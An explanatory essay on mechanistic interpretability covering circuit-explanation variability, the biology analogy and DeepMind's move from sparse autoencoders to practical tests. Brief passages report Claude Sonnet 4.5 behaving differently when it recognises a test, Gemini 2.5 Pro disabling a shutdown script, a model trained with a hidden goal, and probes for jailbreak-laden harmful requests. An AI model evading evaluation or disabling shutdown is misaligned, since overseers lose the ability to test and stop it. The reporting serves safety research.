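The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model would file the same explanation. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable part of the model and how to score the result, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement of which layers dominate it and how large it is.

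The main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two analyses lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. If six of ten analyses favor early layers and four favor late ones, F = 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53. For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, reached by 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, reached by 28%, described a small one mainly in the late layers. The score was the most influential of the seven choices, but requiring everyone to use the same one reduced the flip rate only to 59%.

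The headline figure overstates the disagreement about mechanisms. A third of the circuits contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right, so they hardly explain the behavior. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers dominate, the flip rate was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of matched size. The discovered circuits therefore contain real information, but more than a quarter of pairs still differ in which layers dominate.

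Circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, but they largely worked on the tokens used to extract the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

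Mahale found that this could not explain the flips. Two circuits typically failed on different examples, and the agreement between their successes and failures was barely above chance (0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the method of analysis.

Both studies define a circuit by the connections between large components, namely MLP layers and attention heads, and look for one circuit that covers many prompts. An attribution graph connects features on a single prompt, so neither result applies to it directly. Makou and colleagues explicitly exclude features from their conclusion. But building an attribution graph involves similar choices, such as which transcoder to use, how much to prune and how to group features by hand. Mahale's design would work just as well for measuring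 how much those choices affect the resulting explanation.

### How much of a group is necessary

The study closest to the Dallas case starts from an example in Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 neurons. Removing them changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are needed, and tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each 12-neuron group.

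One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify Simba first. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the answer then began with the intermediate step, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. For *The Lion King*, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened mostly when the model was less confident in its original answer.

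A separate experiment shows that a group of neurons can seem to carry information that it doesn't. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also made almost no difference. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model's preference depended on these neurons even though they supplied nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm.

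Anthropic's suppression experiments on Dallas would be open to the same doubt if they stood alone. The California swap resolves it, because replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer to match. Yavuz's results do suggest that the Texas features may be only one of several sets that could support the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had allowed for this, and think a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could manage without it, because several mechanisms often contribute to the same answer. Yavuz tested neurons in small models, and did not use attribution graphs to choose them.

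### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, as economists do, and to test at least one. They argue that a successful intervention shows what changed but not why, since it may have worked through a pathway other than the one the researchers had in mind.

Lin and Liu have limited evidence that papers omit these assumptions. One person read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section on the assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good test score as if it settled the causal question. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not check the rest of each paper. They also agreed only weakly about how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu accept that the counts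 are not estimates for the whole field, and they rely on their logical argument instead. They answer the objection that formal rules are premature in a young field by saying that they ask only for the assumptions that researchers' own experiments already require.

Setting tests in advance helps only if the tests can fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for explaining a two-layer transformer. On the original network, three tests were certain to succeed because of how McCann had built the explanation and the predictions. The fourth could have passed or failed, and the explanation narrowly missed its threshold.

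Although *Towards Monosemanticity* was among the ten papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* was not. It has much of what Lin and Liu ask for. Its authors say which agreements are trivial and warn that the graph may show steps that Haiku doesn't take. Lin and Liu would also want to know how each conclusion changes if an assumption fails. In the Dallas case, the main assumption is that the California features act through the pathway that Haiku normally uses for Texas. If they act through a pathway that is usually idle, the swap shows that Haiku can get from a state to its capital, but not that it did so when it answered "Austin".

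## Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? A test of the biology analogy

Anthropic called its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku a "biology", comparing its work to a science that has explained a great deal. Some biologists doubt that their own standard methods can explain a complicated system. One of them, Yuri Lazebnik, wanted to test those methods on a problem that already has an answer, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio.

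The biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and color. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which radios go silent. One laboratory discovers that a long extendable rod is essential and names it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds radios that play without the rod but need a graphite part instead. After a controversy, someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The rod and the graphite part are presumably antennas for different wavebands, but the biologists could not learn that from any of these experiments.

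The biologists can replace a part that looks burnt, but they will probably never repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because those parts look normal and are connected correctly. An engineer could repair it, and Lazebnik thinks the difference is language. Engineers have circuit diagrams with standard symbols and a value for every component, while biologists draw a favorite protein with arrows to everything else. His colleagues might object that cells are too complex for engineering methods, but he replies that an approach that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one.

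### Three games on one chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real experiment of the kind Lazebnik had imagined. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviors.

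We already know how the chip works, which is not true of a brain. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis should lead toward a description like this.

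The researchers damaged each transistor in turn by holding it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might.

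A textbook adder shows how the mistake happens. It adds two binary digits, a and b, using five NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

- c = NAND(a, b)
- d = NAND(a, c)
- e = NAND(b, c)
- sum digit = NAND(d, e)
- carry digit = NAND(c, c)

For 1 + 1, c is 0, so d and e are both 1. The sum digit is then 0 and the carry digit is 1, giving 10, which is two in binary. If damage holds c at 1, the circuit still gets 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 right, but it outputs 01 for 1 + 1. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only game that uses this circuit to add 1 and 1 before its first frame. The damage then stops Donkey Kong but not the other games, although it would stop any program that needed the same sum.

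More behaviors would have made the mistake easier to notice. Zhou and colleagues, by comparison, could check 365 classes for damage when they removed a neuron. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have been more meaningful if they had controlled the code the chip ran, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They used the games because neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation in a brain.

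Tuning curves were also misleading. The researchers counted how often each transistor switched on during the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared, and plotted this against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew that none of the five they displayed is directly related to it. Transistor activity and brightness probably both varied between stages of the game. The tuning curves for InceptionV1's curve detectors are better evidence because the Clarity team drew its own stimuli, while Jonas and Kording relied on whatever the games displayed.

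They also analyzed the wiring with an algorithm they had developed for maps of neural connections. It sorted the transistors around three registers into types. One type stores information between clock ticks, two mostly invert signals, and another controls when the registers can use a shared data line. These types reflect real differences in how the chip uses its transistors, though physically the chip has only one kind. But a list of types doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

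The paper next applied Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's. Across five regions, the test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's known influence on the registers. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes a similar failure in a brain circuit, where the mechanisms that keep the circuit running under disturbance also made the test fail.

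Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns with non-negative matrix factorization, which the Clarity team also applied to the weights of its high-low frequency detectors. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These findings are true but explain little about how the chip processes information. The Clarity team learned more from its factors partly because it then tested them on textures.

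Jonas and Kording tested what they call the "naïve use" of these methods on a chip that was only starting up. They conclude that neuroscientists wouldn't understand a processor with their current approaches, not that they never could. They recommend trying new methods on processors first, since a field tends to do well when it can measure its progress. Testing methods this way is closer to the benchmarks that Olah distrusts than to natural history. Some interpretability researchers have done the equivalent. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data.

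### The advantages of an artificial network

Four years after the chip study, Olah published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's, though he says he doesn't know much about neuroscience. One reason is that he has fewer distinct neurons to study. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network repeats each neuron across the image. The chip study had nearly all the advantages on his list.

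| Advantage | InceptionV1 | The chip |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recordings | Every neuron, on millions of images | Every transistor, during three start-ups |
| Complete wiring | Every connection and its strength | Every connection, and a known rule for each transistor |
| Few distinct parts | About 1,000 neurons in the early layers | 3,510 transistors of one type |
| Inputs made to excite one part | Feature visualization | None |
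| Easy interventions | Remove neurons or edit weights | Damage any transistor |
| A shared specimen | Researchers elsewhere study the same network | Anyone can run the same simulation |

Complete access lets researchers check an explanation quickly, but they still have to think of one. The missing advantage, an equivalent of feature visualization, might have helped them do that. For a chip, this would be a search for programs that make a given transistor switch as often as possible. If the best programs for one transistor consisted almost entirely of additions, a researcher would have a good clue to its function.

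### Reading the wiring

Olah's second advantage includes what he considers one of the main ideas behind circuits, that someone willing to look can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights of the network". For example, a person can read the five lines of the adder, work through the four possible inputs, and see that the circuit adds, without running a game. Jonas and Kording had the same information for the whole chip, but they used it to build the simulation and to sort transistors into types. They say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. The Clarity team did take this further step with its curve detectors.

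Reading a circuit requires knowing what its signals stand for. In the adder, a high voltage represents the digit 1. If a low voltage represented 1 instead, the same five gates would no longer add. One output would indicate whether a and b are equal, and the other whether at least one of them is 1. The wiring alone doesn't determine which description is right. Researchers face the same problem when they label features in a network, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR.

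The chip is also an odd stand-in for a trained network. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network to a compiled program and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. In this analogy, Jonas and Kording studied the machine. Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same transistors and differ in their code, which Jonas and Kording didn't analyze, so they were unlikely to find a transistor specialized for one game. A network's ability to recognize dogs is in its weights, so it can have a neuron specialized for dogs. Methods that look for specialized parts may therefore work better on networks than they did on the chip.

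However, networks do have parts that work more like an adder. A researcher who removed Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 and tested the model only on journal citations might have called it a citation feature, repeating the Donkey Kong mistake.

Lazebnik's complaint about language only partly applies. Researchers assign a number to every connection in an attribution graph, as an engineer would, but they still describe the features it connects in phrases such as "say a capital". Two engineers will read the same circuit diagram the same way, but nobody has shown that two interpretability researchers would group and label the features of one graph the same way.

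### Which analogies make predictions

In October 2021 Olah posted *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), warning that he might not stand by it after more thought. He finds that comparisons with physics encourage researchers to zoom out, while comparisons with biology encourage them to look closely at internal structure. Some of his biological comparisons lead to claims that an experiment could refute.

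Convergent evolution is the best of these analogies. Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, and Olah compares this with different networks learning the same feature. If the comparison holds, a feature found in one network should turn up in others, as high-low frequency detectors did. Olah notes that the match is imperfect because the familiar biological cases are abilities such as flight, while a shared feature is internal, more like two species evolving the same chemical.

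Neural networks can also be compared to the networks through which genes switch one another on and off. Biologists simplify these by looking for recurring patterns. In the "toggle switch", two genes inhibit each other and each reinforces itself, so one usually dominates. Olah sees the same pattern, spread over several layers, in InceptionV1's pathways for dog heads facing left and right. If he is right, a picture with faint signs of both directions should leave one pathway dominant, and deleting the inhibitory weights should leave both active. Anyone with the network could test these predictions. He adds that many of the biologists' methods assume each part connects to only a few others, which isn't true of most neural networks.

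He also suggests, with low confidence, that neurons compete as variants of a gene do. In his account, several neurons start to detect the same thing early in training, one does it best, and the others end up with different functions. Researchers could check whether this happens by examining copies of a network saved during training.

Other comparisons explain less. Olah had seen some of the largest image networks replace general high-low frequency detectors with more specialized ones, and he wondered whether larger models resemble larger ecosystems, with room for more specialists. But he doubted that larger ecosystems generally work that way, and none of the alternatives he considered seemed quite right. The pattern may well be general, since Cammarata later saw car neurons split in a similar way, but the ecological comparison is not evidence for it.

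Olah likens interpretability researchers to the first anatomists, who described what they found before anyone knew the organizing principles. This is mainly an argument for patience. The comparison may be accurate, but it fits a field making no progress as well as one moving slowly toward a theory, and the same is true of the comparison with Hooke's microscope. Biology also has less encouraging precedents. Lazebnik's field, the study of how cells kill themselves, was producing about 10,000 papers a year when he wrote his essay, and he feared that the more facts biologists collected, the less they understood. More than 23,000 publications on a single protein, p53, seemed only to have made its function more mysterious. Anyone who appeals to the history of biology has to explain why interpretability is more like the discovery of cells than the study of p53.

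### What neuroscientists made of it

Anthropic's researchers still use the comparison. In a January 2026 remark to MIT Technology Review, quoted by Futurism, Joshua Batson said that tracing what happens inside a model during a task is "very much a biological type of analysis", and "not like math or physics". This is a fair description of the Haiku case studies, but less so of the handwritten curve circuit. Futurism also likens sparse autoencoders to organoids, the miniature organs used in experiments. That comparison is looser, because biologists grow organoids from living cells, while an autoencoder is a separate network that can learn features that the model it was trained on doesn't use.

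Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* says that these researchers don't assume a model has a tidy underlying logic. The 6502 chip had one because its designers built it from modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the chip study, points out that nobody knows whether a similar hierarchy could summarize the brain. Nobody knows this about large language models either, so a method that worked on the 6502 might still fail on them.

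In March 2026 Olah made his case to neuroscientists in a keynote over Zoom at Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference that drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. He asked that the talk not be posted, so what follows relies on one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), which a neuroscientist wrote about a month later, partly from notes taken in the dark.

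Olah told the audience that they could help people understand what AI companies are making. By this account, he gave two main reasons. Language models have neurons, as brains do, and they are easier to study, so scientists who can't understand them probably can't understand the brain. He also spoke of a window of two to three years to influence the effects of AI. The attendee thinks the talk went over poorly. An openly antagonistic question drew applause, and people posted memes in the conference chat.

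The attendee accepts both of Olah's technical arguments and adds that a biologist could not understand a radio in 2002 and a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor in 2017, but a neuroscientist can "maybe" understand a chatbot. Although the chatbot is the most complicated of the three, the attendee thinks the methods suit it better because language models are probably closer to brains than radios or processors are.

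The attendee's objection was about motive. Ten years ago, neuroscience attracted both people who wanted to study intelligent systems and people who wanted to understand brains. The attendee believes that most of those interested in intelligent systems have since left for AI, where there is much more money, and that Olah was addressing those interested in brains. The attendee is probably still more interested in worm intelligence than in superhuman intelligence.

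## Google DeepMind's turn to practical tests: understanding against usefulness

Neel Nanda, Olah's former colleague, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 the team gave SAEs lower priority, partly because a far simpler method had outperformed them on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team now asked what a method lets people do that they couldn't do before, whereas Olah had wanted researchers to ask whether its findings are true. This is the clearest break with the naturalist stance from inside Olah's circle.

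### Detecting harmful intent

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the team could not check its dictionaries against one. Instead, it looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs might outperform other methods. It chose detecting whether a user wants help causing harm, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

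The simple method was a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labeled prompts, and treats a high total as a sign of harm. An SAE probe does the same with a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has so many weights that it can fit irrelevant patterns in its training data, such as punctuation, and a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this.

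They trained both kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using about 4,000 prompts. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned some requests into harmless ones that still looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that were not in the training data. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

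- The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.
- A probe on the single best SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- Probes on about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

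A loss of 0.048 leaves a score of about 0.951. The original probe puts about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, compared with about 49 in 1,000 for the probe on the reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the ordinary probe. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, or a vague idea that depends on who labels the prompts. An SAE's features for accidental patterns may also be as clean as its features for real ones. So the results for sparse probes test a guess about what makes a classifier robust as much as they test SAEs. The result for the probe on the SAE's reconstruction doesn't depend on that guess. That probe could use as many weights as the ordinary one and still did worse, so the SAE had lost information that matters for unfamiliar prompts.

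SAEs did help with the experiment itself. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences, which presumably made the linear probe more robust too. Comparing final scores does not measure this contribution from the SAE.

The team changed course because of several results, not just one task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets and found no way to combine the two that consistently beat ordinary methods alone. They could also find flaws in datasets without using SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the gains disappeared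 whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative. Other groups had reported poor results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer them. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where they beat other methods.

Linear probes have their own weaknesses. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to recognize harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar data, but the probes caught only 0 to 30.5% of the harmful requests in a collection they had not seen. When the researchers changed "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", and made similar substitutions throughout the data, the probes still called most of the requests harmful because they had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

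This doesn't contradict DeepMind's near-perfect score, because the two teams trained their probes and measured performance differently. DeepMind had removed obvious cues and trained on harmless prompts that contained alarming text. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so if every score falls on new data, the ranking can stay good while a fixed cutoff misses nearly every prompt it should flag. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. They redesigned the probes, and the work informed a live system that watches for attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. Using probes first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model gave fewer errors than using that model for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Attackers who adapt to the probes still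 get through about as often.

### AxBench and the search for better features

Two months before DeepMind's announcement, Stanford researchers had published a broader comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* took 500 concepts for each test from the automatic labels of DeepMind's public SAEs. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and then steer, which means making Gemma include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

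One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the concept's direction is (3, 0), and adding more of it to the activations should strengthen the concept.

A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

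score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, but a single grade of zero makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best variant | – | 0.741 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
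| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The lowest possible nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that SAE steering scored zero on at least 83% of answers.

Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from the automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge lean toward single words and miss abstract themes. When they ignored these labels and used labeled examples to choose the feature, SAEs nearly caught up with the best methods at detection, but steering did not improve.

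Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but that text may not match what the feature makes the model write. One early-layer feature activated on the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect until the model's output degenerated into repetitions of "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later-layer feature for the word "hair" produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features both responded strongly to a concept in the input and had a strong effect on the output. This is a problem for close reading, because a label can accurately describe what activates a feature and still be a poor guide to its effect.

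Arad and colleagues' remedy is to amplify each feature once on a neutral phrase and keep it only if the words it should promote become more likely. In the larger Gemma model, this raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had scored about 0.6, and prompting about 1.07. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's figures of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered features already beat those figures, so the filter explains only part of the gain. The filtered scores also leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter.

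Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered about as well as LoRA on several forums, though prompting was still ahead. Most of the benefit remained when they dropped Arad's filter, so a good description of what activates a feature can predict its effect after all. But prompting also improved with their simpler labels, and because they kept only the best matches, the result shows that some SAE features steer well, not that a typical one does. Researchers are still looking for ways to tell in advance which features will steer well. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that how close a feature's direction is to its neighbors partly predicts how strongly one has to amplify it.

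DeepMind's finding about unfamiliar data has faced fewer challenges. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports toy experiments in which the test data combine known concepts in new ways. Linear probes and SAEs both failed, but sparse coding recovered the concepts. Sparse coding searches for a sparse description of each input, whereas an SAE's encoder computes one in a single pass. If this result holds in real models, the problem may be the SAE's encoder rather than the idea of sparse features.

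In DeepMind's task and in AxBench, the researchers named the concept beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the conflicting results, because SAEs may be weak tools for acting on a known concept but strong ones for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature is a small example, since someone who already suspected question marks could have counted them without an SAE.

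### Two critics from outside

Stephen Casper wanted tests like these before DeepMind ran them. In 2023 he wrote the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts that judged interpretability by whether it helps people find and fix faults in AI systems. A later installment, *EIS XIII* (2024), discusses Anthropic's SAEs for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper considered the work useful for science, but he saw illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept" rather than evidence that SAEs could compete with other tools for debugging. He also thought Anthropic was overselling the research as safety work.

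The best reply is an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers try to find it. SAEs helped them find it. Uncovering a hidden goal is the kind of diagnostic task Casper had asked for, but the experiment is only a partial answer because the researchers could search a set of training documents. A few of these were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

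Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go much further than Casper and think the whole project of mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, the model wouldn't need to be so large. Any summary also leaves out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

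Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of disappointments, including saliency maps, the BERT illusion and SAEs. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They overstate one piece of evidence in their newsletter, where they write that DeepMind is deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly mentions only SAEs.

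Their argument about size is weaker than it looks, since nobody needs to hold a whole model in mind to explain one part of it. Repeated structure can also shorten an explanation, as symmetry did for the curve circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view of networks, arguing that they contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and state in a form that evidence could refute. Whether this is true of most of a large model is an open question. The earlier point about rare cases still stands, and is close to Nanda's worry that accounts of neurons may be incomplete.

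Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which works "top-down" with patterns across many neurons. DeepMind's good results with linear probes fit this advice. AxBench supports it less, because linear artificial tomography, a standard tool of representation engineering, did slightly better than labeled SAE features at detection and slightly worse at steering.

### The pragmatic vision

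By July 2025 Nanda no longer expected to reverse-engineer a whole model. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes him as thinking that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people "muddle through" if they also used other methods. On 1 December 2025 his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned this view into a program for the field. The post credits Casper and others with making many of its points earlier.

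Under this program, a researcher starts with a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study future models directly, so the researcher picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress toward the goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

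The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey, first author of the Haiku case studies, subtracted a direction that represents awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

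Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve looking inside the model. The DeepMind team saw Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of math problems. They read the reasoning it wrote before acting, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The post admits that the researchers spent months of their year of SAE research improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and that they now think this taught them little about whether SAEs were any good. They could not say how low the error needed to be, or what a smaller but nonzero error meant. Olah and Jermyn made a similar complaint about carefully measuring the wrong quantity. They responded by looking more closely at the features, while DeepMind chose a measurement that mattered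 to someone outside the field.

The program lets researchers explore freely for a set period, ideally about two weeks, after which they should find an objective test of what they learned or move on. The test should not rely only on interpretability concepts. The Clarity team's experiment with right-facing animals would pass this standard, because removing the detector changed how the network classified pictures. The handwritten curve circuit, which reproduced how certain neurons respond to drawn curves, probably would not. The work on curve detectors also took many times longer than two weeks.

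The DeepMind team admits that Lindsey's group works differently, following its curiosity for a month or two and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. The team attributes the group's success to its early access to new models and its "great research taste", and doubts that many readers of the post have these advantages. The team does not deny that taste works, but doubts that a field can rely on it when few people have it and nobody can tell in advance who does.

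### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his own views and not his employer's. Gao wants to understand networks completely, for two reasons. The first is that some questions, such as whether a model is scheming against the people who run it, are hard to settle from behavior. He compares tests of behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger, which shows the program's whole state, quickly reveals how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

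The second is that future systems will probably differ greatly from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs feedback, but he thinks ambitious work can get it from its own measures. One is to replace a model's activations with activations simulated from people's explanations and check whether the model still performs well. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the circuit still performs its task. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

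Gao's evidence of progress is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small completes the "Mary and John" sentences with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team explains behavior of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also stricter, because they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over ordinary text. An average over "Mary and John" sentences would still contain the information that a name is coming. However, his team trained new models to have few connections instead of simplifying an existing one. Gao concedes that the approach cannot scale to the most capable models, but hopes it will reveal patterns that make larger models easier to read.

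A commenter asked what full understanding would mean, since being certain of an answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it, and no person can hold that much detail. If an approximate answer is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a strong objection to the word "fully", but it doesn't affect Gao's argument that understanding more makes a fix more likely to last.

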